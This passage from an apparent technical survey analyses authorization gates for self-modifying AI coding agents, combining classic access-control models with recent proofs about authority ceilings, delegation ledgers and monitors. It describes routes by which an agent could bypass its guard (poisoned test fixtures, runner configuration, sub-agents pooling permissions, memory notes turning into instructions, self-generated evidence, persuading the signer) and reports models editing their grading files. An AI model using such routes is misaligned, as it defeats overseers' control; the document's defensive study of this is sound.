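All of this depends on a complete inventory. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) ties the approval of an agent's skill to everything the skill depends on, including nested skills, packages and services. Its main guarantee does not cover dependencies missing from the inventory, or outside services whose behavior changes while the evidence about them stays the same. The search here has the same limits. If the evaluator downloads an unlisted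 library, the search will not find whoever can change that library.

### Routes by the kind of state involved

A different system would have different chains, but five kinds of state cover most of the routes to a gate.

The most direct routes are through the *guard's rules and the evaluator's code*. The evaluator's code includes the packages it loads, so an agent that can install software on the evaluator's machine can change the evaluator without touching its source code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a coding agent that installs an arbitrary package can do anything the package can do, so the identity and scope that someone approved no longer describe the agent. One remedy it discusses is to tie credentials to a hash of the agent's configuration, so that any change invalidates them and requires a new authorization.

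*Evidence and logs* include the fixtures, the test report, and any record of failures that the guard checks. If that record is incomplete, the guard can apply its rules correctly and still give the wrong result.

*Credentials* may let their holder act without the guard's approval. Giving a credential to a program that takes instructions from the agent creates nearly the same problem as giving it to the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems with several agents, concludes that current frameworks rely on the model, their least trustworthy component, to control authority. If that is right, such routes are probably common, though this doesn't show how often learning systems use them.

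When the coding agent *delegates to new sub-agents*, the company may check its permissions but overlook theirs. Suppose a rule forbids any agent to edit fixtures and submit a proposal in the same job. The coding agent could comply by creating a sub-agent for each task, but the evidence chain would still exist. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that authorizing each successor separately does not constrain the whole population, because siblings can duplicate quotas or combine complementary permissions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires authority to shrink at every step of delegation and invalidates everything derived from a revoked grant. It also treats an overly broad grant to a sub-agent as dangerous even before the sub-agent acts. The safest approach for the search is to count an agent and all its descendants as one writer.

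*Persistent memory* is the hardest to assess in advance, because an item can be harmless when the agent stores it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store an item from *activation authority*, the item's right to influence a later decision or action. It describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow policy, and finally authority to use a tool. For example, the coding agent might note that failures in the payment tests are usually false alarms. The note is a working hypothesis while only the agent reads it, but if the company later lets the guard search the same memory, the note may work as an instruction to ignore those failures.

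The note became part of the approval path without anyone editing it, so the company has to repeat the search whenever readers or writers change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) likewise separates changes to an agent from changes to the context of its authorization, and argues that either can make an earlier authorization out of date.

### Write access and influence

The company can remove every write permission that the search finds, but the agent will still influence the guard because it writes the proposal that the guard has to read. If the search includes the proposal, the closure will therefore always contain the agent. The practical solution is to exclude the proposal from the search, require that the rest of the search never reach the agent, and treat the proposal as the one remaining channel of influence.

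*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) formally distinguishes *de jure* acquisition, in which a user obtains information by using direct authority, from *de facto* acquisition, in which a user obtains information without necessarily having that authority. In the paper's example, Baker has no permission to read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy without any change in either user's permissions.

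One of Bishop and Snyder's four rules for such transfers, called *post*, is that if x can read y and z can write y, information can pass from z to x. Every authorization gate fits this rule, with the guard as x, the proposal as y and the agent as z. They also showed that a program can test whether information could pass between any two points, in time proportional to the size of the system. Information cannot flow along a path that has two passive objects in a row, because something active has to move it between them. In the evidence chain, the fixtures cannot affect the report until the evaluator reads them.

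The company can still narrow the channel, for instance by having the guard accept only the code and the list of requested permissions and ignore the agent's explanation of why the tool is safe. Requiring approval for new fixtures similarly limits the agent to influencing them through proposals that the guard examines. Permissions cannot ensure that the guard judges those proposals well.

### The access-matrix safety question

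A search like the one above examines only current permissions. The agent may have no route today but gain one after three reasonable-looking grants. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could detect this in advance.

They represented permissions as an *access matrix*. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. (Subjects also count as objects, since one program can have rights over another.) The cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has to object o. Commands change the matrix. Each command may first check that certain rights are present, and then performs a fixed sequence of primitive operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. One of their commands allows the owner of a file to let a friend read it:

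if own in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file)

A command *leaks* a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not already contain it. A configuration is *safe* for r if no sequence of commands starting from it can leak r. Many leaks, such as sharing a file, are harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend first deleting the "reliable" subjects, whom the user trusts not to pass the right on even though they could. The company would delete its security team from the matrix and then ask whether the right to deploy could appear in any new cell, particularly in the agent's row.

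No algorithm can decide for every protection system whether it will leak a right. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape, out of permissions. Each cell of the tape is a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has to itself, and another such right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move by deleting some rights and entering others, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do that, so none can decide whether an arbitrary protection system will leak a right. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide this for every starting matrix.

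If the system never creates anything, the question becomes decidable. But Harrison and colleagues showed that it is still PSPACE-complete, so the time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially. Forbidding new sub-agents would therefore make the question answerable in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

The question is also decidable if every command performs only one primitive operation. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found that the complexity proof for this case relied on a false assumption, and they supplied a corrected proof. The restriction is severe, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

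The result rules out a general-purpose checker for every possible permission scheme, but it does not prevent the company from checking its own gate. Harrison and colleagues stressed that a designer may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a useful class of systems.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, instead fixed the rules in advance. They observed that protection primitives can look simple but interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments miss things that an adversary can use. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published a further algorithm in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. Their *take-grant* model is a graph in which labeled arrows represent rights.

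Only four rules can change the graph. If x has the *take* right over y, x can acquire any right that y has. If x has the *grant* right over y, x can give y any right that x has. A subject can also create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it, and can remove its own rights.

*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) explains why it is easy to determine whether x can ever acquire a right over y. Subjects connected by take or grant arrows form an *island*, and if they cooperate, any right that one of them has can reach all the others. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because cooperating subjects can pass rights backward along them. Certain paths through passive objects, called *bridges*, connect islands. The answer depends on whether these connections join x to something that already has the right. A program can check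 this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create an unlimited number of new objects.

In the coding example, it is reasonable to model the agent's control of the runner's configuration as a take right over the runner, since whoever configures the runner can use what it holds:

agent —take→ runner —deploy→ production

The agent can get the right to deploy by using the take rule once. Removing the take arrow is not enough if the runner also issues temporary tokens to the agent and therefore has a grant right over it. The test still finds a route, because the runner could grant its own deploy right to the agent.

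Whether this route matters depends on how far the company trusts the runner. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) covers the narrower case of *theft*, in which a subject acquires a right that no original holder grants away. The agent could steal the right to deploy only if it could acquire a take right over some holder. If nobody has a take right over the runner, the rules provide no way to create one, so theft from the runner is impossible. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must actively take part in a transfer. That number is one while the agent has its take right. A company that wants two people to stand between the agent and production could use this calculation to check its setup.

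The contrast between the two models suggests keeping the ways permissions can move few and fixed. A proposal to add a new way, such as a command that lets sub-agents exchange tokens, then deserves more scrutiny than a proposal to grant one more permission, because it may invalidate the method of analysis as well as its latest result. Within fixed rules, the test is fast enough for the guard to run on the graph that each proposed grant would produce. Harrison and colleagues thought that someone about to give away a right should, at a minimum, be able to tell whether it might leak further, and a guard should probably meet that standard too.

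The graph also has to match the real system. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concluded that the model can find security flaws in existing systems if it has the proper extensions. Modeling an agent harness would also require extensions, since none of the four rules describes a stored note that turns into an instruction. Proofs that learning cannot widen a system's authority generally assume that such routes are already closed.

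### Biba's integrity rule

The take-grant test follows rights, so it can miss the evidence chain, in which the agent never acquires any right over the guard. The Biba model, a rule from Kenneth Biba's 1977 MITRE report, does catch it. Biba compares a direct threat to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. The evidence chain is an indirect threat because the agent changes only what the evaluator consumes.

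Under the *strict integrity* policy, every subject and object has an integrity level, written il. A subject may read only objects at its own level or higher, and may write only to objects at its own level or lower. It follows that information can never pass from a lower level to a higher one. Applied to each step of the evidence chain, the rule gives

il(guard) ≤ il(report) ≤ il(evaluator) ≤ il(fixtures) ≤ il(agent)

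The chain is therefore permissible only if the company trusts the agent at least as much as it trusts the guard. Otherwise, the company has to remove at least one of these accesses. The runner chain fails in the same way, since il(runner) ≤ il(configuration) ≤ il(agent).

The guard has to read a proposal that the agent wrote, so applying the rule strictly would prevent the gate from working. MITRE describes two weaker policies. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a subject's level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After reading a proposal, the guard would drop to the agent's level and could no longer write a decision that the runner was allowed to trust. The *ring* policy restricts writing but lets a subject read anything. The subject must then validate what it reads, and someone must verify that it does so correctly.

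The ring policy suits the proposal, but using it everywhere would permit the evidence chain, because the evaluator could read fixtures of any quality and still write a trusted report. It would probably be sensible to apply the strict rule to fixtures, reports and configuration, and use the ring policy only for the proposal. This is close to Clark and Wilson's rule for unprotected input, and it limits how much validation code someone has to verify.

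### The confused deputy

The build runner poses another problem even if its code is correct and nobody's permissions change. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept a statistics file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

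The user never gained the right to write to the billing file, which the compiler already had. A system can therefore be safe in Harrison and colleagues' sense and still lose its billing records. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write to the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. The compiler's code for writing output was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators added the permission.

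For the coding agent, Hardy's case suggests checking who chose the destination of everything the runner writes and whose authority the runner uses to write there. If the agent's configuration sets the destination and the runner writes with its own deployment credential, the runner is a confused deputy. Reviewing the runner's code might not reveal this, because the fault comes from running correct code with an extra permission.

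Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the kind of ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, which both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one ticket for its statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

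*Agent-ZTA* (2026) applies a related idea to delegation among AI agents. Each request identifies the delegation chain it relies on, and the system does not silently combine unrelated chains to gain permissions. The delegation policy, not the agent's own claim, determines which chains can support a request. If the build runner worked this way, a job started by the agent's configuration would carry only the agent's authority, and the runner could use the deployment credential only for a release the guard had approved.

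## Can it be proved that learning never widens a system's authority?

Two papers from 2026 prove, under certain premises, that learning never widens an agent's authority. Each proof compares a limit that someone set before deployment with whatever the agent later becomes. The proofs hold whatever the agent learns, provided that it can't reach the limit or the gate and that the gate has accurate information about what each action could do. The second premise is the harder one to meet.

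### A frozen identity and a ceiling on effects

An operator can't authorize a learning agent by a hash of its weights, because that hash is out of date after the first update. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) therefore tie the agent's identity to the operator's decisions. A file called the *seed* states what the agent is for, what it must never do, and the most authority it may have. The system computes a hash of the seed each time it starts. Weights, memories, skills and tool versions are outside the seed, so they can change without changing the hash. Any change to the agent's maximum authority changes the hash, so anyone who knows the approved hash can detect it.

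A matching hash shows that the seed is the approved one, and the hash can cover the gate's code too. But a machine could store the right files and run different code, so an outside auditor would also need proof of what is running.

The ceiling limits effects, which Qin and colleagues arrange in a *lattice*. A lattice is an ordered structure in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both. In the version they tested, a program either has a given type of effect or doesn't, so each element is a set of effect types. The types include writing to a particular class of files, using the network, reading secrets, altering tests and altering policy. No type ranks above another, so permission to alter policy doesn't imply permission to write source code.

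Before a program π runs, a verifier inside the guard computes A(π), the set of effects the program might have. The gate allows the program only if A(π) ⊆ L, where L is the ceiling. Suppose L for the coding agent is {read repository, write source, run tests}. The test tool reads the repository and runs tests, so the gate allows it. If a version of the tool also uploaded timing data to an outside service, A(π) would include sending data over the network, which is not in L. The gate would refuse that version even if the agent had labeled it "local test helper."

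### The bound on unauthorized effects

The main premise is that the learned parts of the system can't write to the seed, the ceiling, the store of operator signatures, or the code of the verifier and gate. They can only influence which programs the agent proposes. One of these learned parts reads past refusals and formulates a general rule about what to avoid, and that rule may be completely wrong. Qin and colleagues prove that over n decisions

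Pr(at least one executed effect lies outside L) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) is the chance that the verifier underestimates a program's effects at least once in n decisions, δ_impl is the chance that a program gets around the gate through a flaw in the implementation, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes a different seed or policy without the hash revealing it.

Suppose a program had an effect outside L. If it went through the gate and the gate used the right ceiling, then A(π) ⊆ L. If the verifier was also right, the program's real effects were within A(π) and therefore within L, which contradicts the assumption. So the program got around the gate, the gate used the wrong ceiling, or the verifier was wrong. The bound is the sum of the probabilities of these three failures. A bad learned rule can make the agent propose foolish things, which leads to more refusals but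 doesn't add a term to the sum.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that one form of this claim is true by definition, since whatever a gate allows lies within what the gate allows. Their theorem is more than a tautology because L limits real effects, which can differ from the gate's assessment of them, and δ_A(n) measures that difference.

### Why a small error rate is not enough

Suppose the verifier has a false-allow rate of 1 in 10,000 per decision and its errors are independent. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one false allow is

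1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

An agent that takes 500 actions a day makes 10,000 decisions in 20 days. To bring the chance of at least one error in that period down to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million decisions. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly three million independent tests without an error.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption for an agent that learns. If the verifier regularly wrongly accepts one kind of program, and that kind helps the agent finish its work, training will make it more common. The verifier's error rate in use then rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. This can happen without the agent intending to evade the gate.

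The bound is therefore independent of learning only if δ_A(n) holds for every sequence of proposals the agent might make. This worst case is severe for a verifier that always gives the same answer to the same program, because an agent that finds a program that wrongly passes can submit it again and again. Qin and colleagues argue that the unsolved problem no longer grows with the agent's competence. That is right if the verifier makes no errors, but a more competent agent is presumably more likely to find any errors it does make.

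### New skills and signed changes

An agent that writes its own skills can combine them in ways nobody has reviewed. Suppose the ceiling allows the agent to read a password, because some tests need one, and to use the network. A skill that does both could send the password to an outside server. Checking the union of the two effects against the ceiling doesn't catch this, because if each effect is within the ceiling, so is their union. Qin and colleagues therefore treat "secret data reaches the network" as a separate effect, which the ceiling can exclude.

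Their second theorem covers skills built from certified basic operations by sequence, choice and bounded loops. When the verifier assesses a combination, it must count the effects of both parts and any interaction they could create. If it doesn't underestimate either part, it won't underestimate the combination. By induction, the agent can add any number of admitted skills without exceeding the ceiling.

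The theorem covers an interaction only if someone has thought of it and given it an effect type. It also applies only to combinations that the gate checks as one program. If one skill saves the password to memory today and another sends the contents of memory next week, the gate has to keep a record of where the data came from.

The operator can still raise the ceiling on the system's authority. Under the third theorem, the system accepts an unsigned update only if the update does nothing but tighten the rules. An update that removes five permissions and adds one needs the operator's signature, which covers the current hash, the old and new seeds, the reason, the time and a nonce. The chance that the agent widens its own authority is then at most the chance that it forges a signature, finds two seeds with the same hash, or exploits an implementation flaw. If the cryptography is sound, nearly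 all of that risk is in the implementation. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the agent persuades the operator to sign.

### What the experiments measured

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on ToolGym-GI, a set of software repair tasks, with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each task had a buggy source file and a failing check. The agent could write anything to any file and describe its action in any way. Repeated messages that the check was still failing put pressure on the agent.

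Without a gate, each model edited the file that graded it in all 12 runs of its hardest task. Across all tasks, Mistral did so in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%. None of these edits produced a passing result, and the models rarely or never tampered with the file on tasks they could solve honestly.

With the gate, neither model carried out a forbidden effect in any run. Qin and colleagues say this result holds by construction, because the same monitor defines and blocks forbidden effects. The gate's effect on task success, however, is an empirical result. On one task, Qwen fixed the bug in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On its hardest task, each model failed to fix the bug in every run, with or without the gate, so the gate stopped the tampering without improving the model's work.

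Qin and colleagues had to test the verifier's own error rate separately. They wrote 32 attempts to reach a forbidden effect, using eight kinds of disguise for each of four effects, such as reading a secret or changing a log. A monitor that judged actions by their names and stated intent allowed 75% of the attempts. Matching on keywords reduced this to 50%, and working out which file the code referred to reduced it to 25%. In the remaining failures, the program named one file but affected another. A monitor that also traced the files the program opened allowed none of the attempts.

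The drop from 75% to zero is good evidence that a gate should judge effects instead of names, but weak evidence that δ_A is very small. Even if the 32 attempts had been a random sample of what an agent might try, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. They were not a random sample, and because all four effects gave the same results, they amount to something closer to eight tests. A companion paper, *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), adds that the suite included a kind of disguise that had defeated the earlier monitors before the tracer existed.

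The tracer also detects only files opened inside the process it monitors. A lower-level tracer would be needed to cover separate programs that the agent starts. Qin and colleagues include this gap in δ_impl, which they did not measure, so the tracer partly moves the uncertainty from one term of the bound to another.

An agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions gets little done, so a further experiment tested whether agents learn from being refused. Each agent wrote a rule based on the refusals it had received, then faced new types of forbidden action. The share of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen, and from 55% to 43% for a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini. With only seven new tasks per model, none of these differences was statistically significant. When the reasons for the refusals were shuffled, the share fell just as far for Mistral and further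 for the other two. The agents had apparently learned general caution instead of the operator's rule, which supports keeping the guarantee independent of anything they learn.

### Authority that moves below a ceiling

In Qin and colleagues' design, everything under the ceiling is available from the first day. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes a more flexible grant, which fixes three things: a ceiling B, a smaller starting authority P₀, and a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. When the system proposes a new level of authority, the monitor applies

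P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

so that the active authority is the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. Suppose B is {edit source, run tests, push branches} and the agent starts with permission to edit and test. If the system proposes adding permission to push branches and to deploy, the intersection removes deployment. Permission to push is within the ceiling, but the agent gets it only if it meets an evidence condition in the grant. Reducing authority needs no evidence.

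Only a new grant from the user can change B. If authority instead followed what the task seemed to require, someone could widen it by planting a false memory, because the agent's own state and plan determine what it seems to need.

The list of permitted changes addresses the problem that an agent can change while its permissions stay the same. For example, a company might replace the agent's model with one from another provider. Every action would still be within the ceiling, but the agent would no longer be the one the company assessed. If the list doesn't include that kind of change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. The paper identifies six classes of change to watch for.

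| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instruction, skill or stored memory | Reassess the agent and continue only if the grant allows this class of change |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access | Recompute the active authority |
| Delegation | New sub-agent | Give it narrower authority tied to its subtask |
| Task phase | Moving from testing to pushing a branch | Require explicit approval for the new phase |
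| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track its source and review high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Changed sandbox, verifier or approval policy | Stop until an outside authority makes the update |

A change of phase can be easy to miss, because the model, the harness and every tool may be identical before and after.

The proof that no change takes the agent beyond B resembles Qin and colleagues' argument. For an action a in state S_t, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(S_t, a) the effects that actually follow. Then

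Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

The monitor checks the middle step when it admits the action, and the intersection guarantees the last step. The first step is a premise, the counterpart of assuming that δ_A is zero. The proof also requires complete mediation, a monitor that the agent can't alter, and sub-agents that never receive more authority than their parents.

The paper shows how the guarantee can fail even if the monitor follows its rules exactly. Suppose the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests, which it is allowed to do, but the test runner now sends its output to an outside server. The monitor checks the run against its outdated record of the system, classifies it as an ordinary test run, and allows it. The agent can repeat this any number of times, so the number of unauthorized effects has no limit. The paper reports no experiments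 and does not establish how often this happens in practice.

### Evidence that the agent produces about itself

Companies often want to give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. Suppose the coding agent starts with permission to edit source and run tests. After 50 passing test runs it may push branches, and after 20 pushes without a reported fault it may deploy. The agent can produce 50 passing runs either by writing good code or by writing tests that always pass. Once it can push branches, it can make 20 harmless pushes. In the worst case, its authority therefore includes deployment from the first day, and the intermediate stages do not tighten the security bound.

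*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* makes this precise by calculating which levels of authority the agent could reach. The calculation starts with the agent's initial authority and adds each level for which the agent could produce the required evidence using the levels already included, repeating until there are none left to add. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, it could reach the full authority ceiling.

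A tighter bound needs at least one condition that the agent can't bring about. If deployment requires the security lead's signature, no sequence of test runs and pushes is enough, so the bound excludes deployment unless the lead signs. An evaluation that the agent can't run on itself or a condition based on the date would also work.

Test results can still be a good reason to expand authority below the ceiling, because a reliable agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes. But authority tends to accumulate, since evidence that once justified a permission doesn't disappear. The paper suggests removing permissions the agent hasn't used for some time. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, because the agent could earn them again.

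Evidence can also remain true but stop applying. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions without changing the agent or invalidating the test results. The system then reduces the agent's authority, for instance by lowering its trading limit or requiring human approval. Similarly, a change that the agent has learned can be a reason to reassess its authority, but it can't give the agent new authority.

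Reducing a system's authority does little good if queued orders can still go through on old approvals. Shajari gives each level of effective authority a number called an epoch. If the system approves an order in epoch 41 and the trading limit falls before anyone submits it, the current epoch becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the order. Shajari tested this in a simulated trading system, where the gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. The tests did not cover the harder case in which authority changes while the order is being carried out.

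### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Both proofs apply to a single agent, and *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* explicitly leaves populations of agents as an open problem. Zhu and Wang show why this matters with an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two successors that both pass every check and inherit the limit of 100. Together they can spend 200 without either exceeding its own limit.

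Their solution is an external ledger that divides authority among successors instead of copying it. For each original grant, the ledger enforces

amount already spent + amounts that active agents may still spend ≤ original grant

If the first agent has spent 25 units, its successors can share at most 75. The ledger deactivates the first agent and activates the successors in a single transaction. If it did this in two steps, a crash between them could leave both generations active.

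Rollback has a similar problem, because restoring an old version of an agent's code also restores its old hash, and an approval tied to the hash alone would appear valid again. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new generation with a new serial number, and they require fresh evidence and authorization for it. Money spent by its predecessors still counts against the budget. In one of their tests, an agent used 90 of 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

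Revocation has to reach descendants that are offline. Each generation's record lists all its ancestors, and the ledger checks this list for revoked ancestors before every protected action. A descendant that has been offline for a month is refused as soon as it attempts a protected action. It can continue only under a new grant from an outside authority.

Zhu and Wang prove these properties from ten premises, including complete mediation, a complete family tree and sound classification of effects. They then compare their ledger with simplified versions of other policies on 32 cases, 14 that should be allowed and 18 that should be refused.

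| Policy | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Keep the grant for as long as the session lasts | 14 of 32 |
| Require new approval after any change | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke permissions along delegation chains | 23 of 32 |
| Apply a fixed ceiling to each generation separately | 29 of 32 |
| Use the full ledger | 32 of 32 |

Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified policies, so the scores don't estimate how often each policy would fail in use. Twenty-four of the cases concern changes to a single agent, where a separate ceiling is usually enough. The three violations the ceiling missed involved copying authority to siblings or inheriting it from ancestors.

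They also connected the ledger to two public systems whose agents can modify or reproduce themselves. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one prescribed edit, restarted the edited agent, and confirmed that the ledger accepted the new version and rejected the old one. They did not run the system's open-ended evolution. Their prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request, although the proof requires authentic records, so a company using the design would have to add that check.

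### Premises about access

Some of the premises are demanding but ordinary engineering requirements. A company can test the no-write premise with the closure search described earlier, although one shared memory store could make the premise false again. It can test complete mediation by looking for credentials that work without the gate. The monitor's picture of the system is harder to keep accurate, because a provider can replace a model or remote service without notice. The company can reduce this risk by having the monitor refuse to act on any component whose version it can't confirm, but this will also stop some valid work.

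### Can a gate know what arbitrary code will do?

No verifier can predict the effects of every program exactly, for much the same reason that no algorithm can answer the access-matrix safety question for every system. If a tool runs some program p and then uploads the customer database, predicting the upload requires knowing whether p ever finishes. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to every nontrivial property of what programs do. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues therefore call their theorem "a reduction, not a miracle," because it reduces the safety of a learning agent to the soundness of a fixed verifier.

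The impossibility result rules out exact predictions, but a verifier can still be sound, meaning that it never underestimates a program's effects. A verifier that treated every program as capable of anything would be sound, but it would reject everything. How much useful work a sound verifier can allow depends on the programs it checks. It could probably allow most useful work done by short programs built from a few known operations. For arbitrary shell commands and downloaded packages, it would have to reject a great deal or accept some risk of error.

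It is usually better to restrict the code so that less has to be predicted. If the company runs the test tool in a sandbox without a network connection, it doesn't have to work out whether the tool will use the network. Qin and colleagues similarly recommend a limited set of typed actions whose effects a monitor can track. Their strongest monitor checks each basic operation just before it happens, so it can block an operation that nobody predicted from the code.

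These restrictions must apply every time the tool runs, not only while the guard is testing it. Stopping a program partway through can also do harm, even when every operation up to that point was permitted, because a half-converted database may be worse than either the old or the new one.

A monitor that tracks operations can also miss their significance. A test tool that skips the access-control tests still stays within the ceiling, because it only reads the repository and runs tests. Qin and colleagues' monitor classifies any write to an ordinary source file as a code fix, even if the new code has a security flaw. If the tool's selection rules are in an ordinary source file, changing them would also count as a code fix, although they determine what evidence the guard receives. The company could prevent this by giving every file on the approval path a protected label. It would still need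 a way to judge whether a permitted code fix is good.

### Choosing the ceiling

The proofs take the ceiling as given. If the ceiling includes deployment, they guarantee only that the agent will do nothing worse than someone with deployment rights could do, which could be very bad. If the ceiling is too low, the agent can't do useful work and will keep needing new permissions. Neither paper has a general method for choosing it.

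In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues accept that an operator may freeze the wrong limits, and that the guarantee then depends on the operator's key and attention. An operator who has to sign too many requests may stop reading them. The paper suggests lighter approval for routine expansions within a range the operator has already accepted, and more careful approval for new kinds of authority.

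## Who may change the gate itself?

An operator who has frozen the wrong rules needs some way to correct them. Suppose the company's gate blocks any change whose full test run takes longer than an hour. A run took forty minutes when the security team wrote that rule. A year later the repository has grown and a run takes seventy minutes, so the gate blocks every proposed change, including one meant to speed up the tests.

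A mistake in the gate's rule is permanent if nobody can change the rule. But changing the rule is itself a transition, and it needs an approver too, because a bad change could do more harm than a bad tool. That approver also follows rules that may be wrong, so changing those rules requires another approver, and so on. Any working design has to end this regress with a person or part of the system that has no further approver within the design.

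### A gate that never changes

The simplest option is to make the rules read-only for everyone. Whoever wrote them then has final authority, but cannot revise them later. This suits rules that are unlikely to become wrong, such as a ban on proposals that write to the guard's own code. It works poorly for the one-hour limit, because the right limit depends on facts about the repository that keep changing.

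Few gates are strictly fixed, since the company can usually shut the system down and install a different gate. This is effectively a change by an outside authority, but it also causes an outage. Someone will probably make the change in a hurry, with fewer checks than a planned procedure would include, so even a company that wants a fixed gate should decide in advance how it would replace one.

### An outside authority

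The company could instead let the security lead change the rules, with a signature like the one Qin and colleagues require for raising a ceiling. The regress then continues outside the system, where an auditor may review the lead's decisions and someone else may review the auditor. The technical guarantee doesn't depend on where the chain of review ends, because these people are outside the system the agent can edit.

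The main drawback is delay. The one-hour limit blocks all work until the lead is available, and a rule that lets bad tools through stays in force until she notices it. If the company loses the signing key, the gate is fixed again. The agent can't edit the lead, but it may be able to influence her. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) names manipulative influence over humans, alongside direct self-modification, as a way for an AI system to remove its own safeguards.

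### Automatic tightening

A compromise is to let the system tighten its own rules without asking anyone, but require a person to approve any loosening. A rule that is too strict usually just blocks some work, while one that is too loose may let the agent do something irreversible.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime for learning agents that is built this way. Soni uses "release gate" to mean a set of automatic tests, written before a new feature, that the feature must pass without causing any earlier test to fail. Antahkarana's *control ring* corresponds to an authorization gate. It scores each proposed action for novelty and risk and returns one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. An allowed action gets a single-use token, which the programs that carry out actions require.

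Soni's system can propose changes to the ring's policy, but only in a very limited language for editing policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked categories. The language has no term for the evaluation pipeline, the verifier, or the clamps that stop the system from loosening its own thresholds. Nobody can therefore write a proposal that edits these parts, whereas Ganesan's kernel has to recognize and reject edits to protected files. This protection still depends on the program that applies the proposals doing only what the language describes.

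Each proposal goes through a fixed pipeline that replays 500 test cases, 432 of them attacks, and checks the new policy against recorded cases. The pipeline also compares the proposal's predicted effect with the measured one and closes the proposal if they differ. It determines whether the change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of how the proposer labeled it. If a tightening passes every stage, the system may adopt it without human involvement. In Soni's demonstration, the system used evidence from near misses to propose lowering the cutoff for the "notify" verdict from 0.80 to 0.59, so that more actions would trigger it, and then adopted the change automatically.

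Soni checked a simplified model of the ring, the tokens and the supervisor that can halt an agent, by going through all 291 states the model can reach. In every state, three properties held:

- No action took effect without a valid token for that action.
- No agent acted after a pause or kill command had landed.
- No token worked twice.

Soni also ran the checker on three deliberately broken models, and it found the violation in each. This was a sensible test, because a checker that never reports a problem may be faulty. But none of the three properties concerns the direction of policy changes. A summary table lists tightening among the guarantees for the 291 states, but the detailed account of the check doesn't include it.

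The model also accepted one million synthetic, legal execution traces and rejected a handmade trace of a bypass. The accepted traces show that the model permits proper behavior, but they are much weaker evidence that the real program never behaves improperly.

Soni wrote the runtime and reports results only from its own test suite. Soni complains at the start of the paper that safety claims for such systems are almost always "self-graded", and later concedes that the paper's own results are too. Soni planned a long deployment with pass marks fixed in advance and an open challenge for outside attackers, but had completed neither when the paper appeared in July 2026.

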